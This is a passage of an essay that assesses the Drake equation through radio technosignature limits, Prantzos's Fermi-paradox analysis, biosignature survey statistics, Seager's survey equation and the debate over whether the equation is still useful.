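All of these searches look for narrow signals, but modern human transmitters increasingly spread their power over many frequencies. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) therefore used a general radio survey of the sky to look for extra emission from stars within 326 light-years. The search found 51 radio sources that seemed to coincide with stars. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the other was not at its star's position. Among single stars that are roughly Sun-like or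 hotter and have no known natural radio emission, fewer than one in 6,700 has a steady transmitter above a billion watts per hertz. The Earth's total leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, according to an estimate Croft cites, so the search would have missed a planet as noisy as the Earth around any star in the sample.

Failed searches also limit only a product of factors. *The First High Frequency Technosignature Search Survey with the Sardinia Radio Telescope* (2024) combines everything that determines how often transmitters appear into one rate and multiplies it by L. If there are fewer than 19 million transmitters, they could appear once a year and each last up to 19 million years, or appear once a century and each last up to 1.9 billion years. We can't tell which from a failed search.

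### What the absence of visitors rules out

In his 2013 paper, Prantzos combined the Drake equation with the Fermi paradox by grouping the factors into three:

$$N = R_{ASTRO} \times f_{BIOTEC} \times L$$

$R_{ASTRO}$ is the number of new habitable planets per year, which he sets at 0.1, and $f_{BIOTEC}$ is $f_l \times f_i \times f_c$. He then supposes that each civilisation spreads outwards from its home at a constant average speed for as long as it lasts. The lack of visitors is puzzling only if the territories of all N civilisations could together cover the galaxy. These examples use a speed of 1% of the speed of light:

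| $f_{BIOTEC}$ | L in years | N | Reach of each civilisation | Is the lack of visitors puzzling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 light-years | no, they cover 0.03% of the galaxy |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 light-years | yes, they could cover it many times over |
| 0.00001 | 10 million | 10 | the whole galaxy | somewhat, but all ten might stay at home |
| 0.00000001 | 10 million | 0.01 | the whole galaxy | no, probably nobody else exists |

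Prantzos calls cases like the one in the second row the "strong Fermi paradox". He reasons that a few civilisations might all have some reason not to travel, but that a large number of independent ones would not. He sets the thresholds at 100 civilisations and a travel speed of 1% of the speed of light, and admits that both are arbitrary. With these thresholds, civilisations should fill the galaxy if they last more than about 400,000 years and $f_{BIOTEC}$ × L is above 1,000 years. Since we see no visitors, those two conditions probably don't both hold. This result is more informative than the radio limits because it links two unknown factors. For example, if civilisations typically last a million years, $f_{BIOTEC}$ is probably below 0.001.

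The conclusion depends on civilisations expanding steadily, which Prantzos notes that some models dispute. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) also question the observation, arguing that people have barely searched for probes or traces of past visits, even on Earth, where artefacts more than about 4 million years old would probably not have survived. An old visit could easily have left nothing we would notice, but it is harder to explain why visitors would have come and then left no one here.

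### Which discovery would help most

N is only as certain as its worst-known factor, so $f_l$ is the obvious target. *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (Chen and Kipping, 2018) compares how much we could learn from different kinds of research about the rate at which life begins. Older fossils on Earth could only raise the lower limit on the rate, because a faster rate always fits an early start at least as well as a slower one. In the paper's analysis, laboratory experiments have the same limitation unless one produces life, a case the paper leaves out because it would be so informative.

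A survey of other planets can set both upper and lower limits on the rate at which life begins. For example, if life had begun on 10 out of 100 Earth-like planets, each 5 billion years old, the rate would be about once per 50 billion years on each planet.

Discovering just one more independent origin of life would greatly reduce the uncertainty in $f_l$. Scharf and Cronin (2015), in *Quantifying the Origins of Life on a Planetary Scale*, estimate that such a discovery could show life begins at least once per billion years in each planetary system. At that rate, life would begin on more than 99% of planets that stay suitable for five billion years. Spiegel and Turner note that this second origin could be found on Earth, if biologists discovered organisms unrelated to all other known life. But even if $f_l$ were known exactly, the other six factors would leave N uncertain by 9.4 orders of magnitude.

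Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, calculated what finding one nearby biosignature (a sign of life, such as a gas that living things produce) would imply for the galaxy. About 3,500 of the galaxy's 10 billion potentially habitable planets lie within 100 light-years of Earth. If a complete survey of them found exactly one with life, the best guess would be that about 3 million planets in the galaxy have life. Starting from a log-uniform prior, they found a probability of more than 95% that the total would then exceed 100,000. Finding none would change little, because it would only make totals above about a million unlikely.

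The conclusion still depends on the prior. Balbi and Grimaldi also tried a pessimistic one, in which each order of magnitude is ten times less likely than the one below it. Applying their formula to it, I get only about an 11% chance of more than 100,000 living planets after the same discovery, up from practically zero. Someone who started with this prior would need a second discovery to be convinced. The result is also weaker if life can travel between stars, since a nearby living planet might then share our origin.

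Finding no life would also be informative, but astronomers would have to search many planets. Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, calculate that finding no life on about 40 planets would show, with 99.9% confidence, that fewer than 20% of such planets have it. About 80 planets would lower this limit to 10%. The calculation assumes that astronomers never overlook life. The 10% limit would still allow nearly a billion planets with life among 10 billion.

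The equation can mislead people who use it to plan research. Vidal and colleagues warn against concluding that we have to know the early factors before investigating the later ones, since astronomers can search for technology without knowing how often life begins. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) challenges another conclusion the equation suggests, that technology must be rarer than life because only some planets with life produce it. The paper compares two Drake-like equations, one for signs of life and one for signs of technology. Technology can outlive its makers and even their star, so its L might be very large.

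A long L alone would probably not make technology more common than life. Signs of life can also last for billions of years, so L could be at most ten times longer. If one living planet in 1,000 produced a civilisation, each civilisation's technology would have to spread to at least 100 other places. Machines that copy themselves could conceivably do this, but nobody knows whether it happens.

### An equation for a survey

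The astronomer Sara Seager of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a version of the equation that predicts what a particular survey will find. The plan was to discover planets with the TESS space telescope as they passed in front of small, cool stars, and then to look for signs of life in their atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope. Her equation is

$$N = N_* \times F_Q \times F_{HZ} \times F_O \times F_L \times F_S$$

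N here is the number of planets on which the survey detects signs of life. Seager explained the factors in an interview, *The Drake Equation revisited* (2013), and RASC Vancouver's *Drake’s Birthday, Seager, Roddenberry & the Odds for Extraterrestrial Life* lists her values:

| Factor | Meaning | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $N_*$ | stars bright enough to study | 30,000 | a count |
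| $F_Q \times F_{HZ}$ | fraction that are quiet and have a rocky planet in the habitable zone | 0.15 | Kepler data |
| $F_O$ | fraction of those planets that the survey can observe | 0.001 | mostly geometry |
| $F_L$ | fraction of those that have life | 1 | a guess |
| $F_S$ | fraction of those where life makes a detectable gas | 0.5 | a guess |

The product is 2.25, so Seager expected about two planets. RASC Vancouver calls them "civilizations", but the gas could come from bacteria. She chose 1 for $F_L$ because she "wanted to be optimistic", and called the result a remote shot.

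The survey's design fixes the first three rows, which multiply to 4.5 planets. The equation has an advantage over Drake's because its first part is known before the search begins, and the search ends with a count that astronomers can compare with the prediction. It also shows in advance that finding nothing on four planets would rule out only values of $F_L \times F_S$ above 53%. More useful than a guess about $F_L$ is the conclusion that, to learn more, astronomers need a telescope that can observe more planets.

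Seager hoped for a discovery within a decade, but none has been confirmed. Some astronomers have reported signs of dimethyl sulfide on the planet K2-18b. On Earth, this gas comes mostly from marine organisms. Vidal and colleagues call the presence of life on K2-18b highly speculative, partly because the gas may also form without life. *The search for habitable planets with biosignature gases* (2018) uses a "Biosignature Drake Equation" to organize its review of the whole field.

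### Should anyone keep the Drake equation?

Both sides of this dispute agree that nobody can calculate N today. The SETI Institute accepts that we have no information about $f_c$ and L, and Kipping, quoted by Futurism, says that people who use the equation as a calculator deserve criticism. They disagree about whether the equation helps people think and search.

Gertz would reduce the equation to $f_d$, the fraction of technological life that we can detect. He argues that a planetary system has over a trillion places where life might begin, counting every comet, pond and hot spring. He concludes that life must begin in almost every system or almost none, and he assumes the first because otherwise searching would be pointless. He drops $f_i$ because intelligence without detectable technology is irrelevant to a search, and $L$ because a signal might outlast its sender. He then redefines $f_d$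 as the chance of a detection each time a telescope points at a new patch of sky.

The choice about life is a reason to search, but it isn't evidence that life is common, so it can't justify removing $f_l$ from an estimate of N. Gertz is more convincing about how to search. Instead of choosing promising stars, astronomers could cover the whole sky. The Allen Telescope Array in California would need 14,000 pointings, which would take 97 days at ten minutes each. Arecibo was far more sensitive, but its much narrower view means it would have needed 392 years. The failed searches also support Gertz to some extent, since Croft needed a sky survey and a star catalogue but not the Drake equation.

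Dividing a hard question into smaller ones can help even if some of the smaller ones are no easier. Frank and Sullivan learned something by separating the factors that astronomers have measured from the ones they haven't, and Seager's equation, which she deliberately modelled on Drake's, helps to show what a mission can achieve. Sutter is right that the Drake equation predicts no better than picking a number at random. He also rejects the defence that it guides discussion, but he relies on too strict a rule, that dividing a question helps only if all the smaller ones are easier. He worries that people spend time debating made-up values instead of looking for life, and he doubts that the equation has helped any mission.

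The equation's defenders mostly reply that critics expect too much of it. Tarter values it for organising our ignorance, and an article from the SETI Institute compares it to a map, which can help you reach a destination without being one. In Nadia Drake's article, David Grinspoon says he has seen no argument that makes the equation obsolete, and that attempts to improve it only confirm its worth. The second point is weak, because people also try to improve things that don't work. Prantzos takes a middle position. He calls putting plausible numbers into the equation "rather meaningless" but thinks it has been extremely useful as a framework.

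They also disagree about whether the equation's omissions are serious. The SETI Institute would include moons by replacing "Earth-like planets" with "habitable worlds". Frank Drake argued that $f_l$ and $f_c$ can absorb colonisation and the natural spread of microbes. The change of wording is easy, but to absorb colonisation, $f_c$ would have to become an average number of inhabited systems instead of a fraction, and that number would depend on how long civilisations had been spreading. Drake also doubted that colonisation would be common. He estimated that settling another star at a tenth of the speed of light would take over a million times more energy than building the same colony near home. Gertz answers that machines need no food, water or air and could travel indefinitely. If he is right, a single civilisation could fill the galaxy with detectable technology, and knowing N would barely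 help us estimate our chance of finding it.
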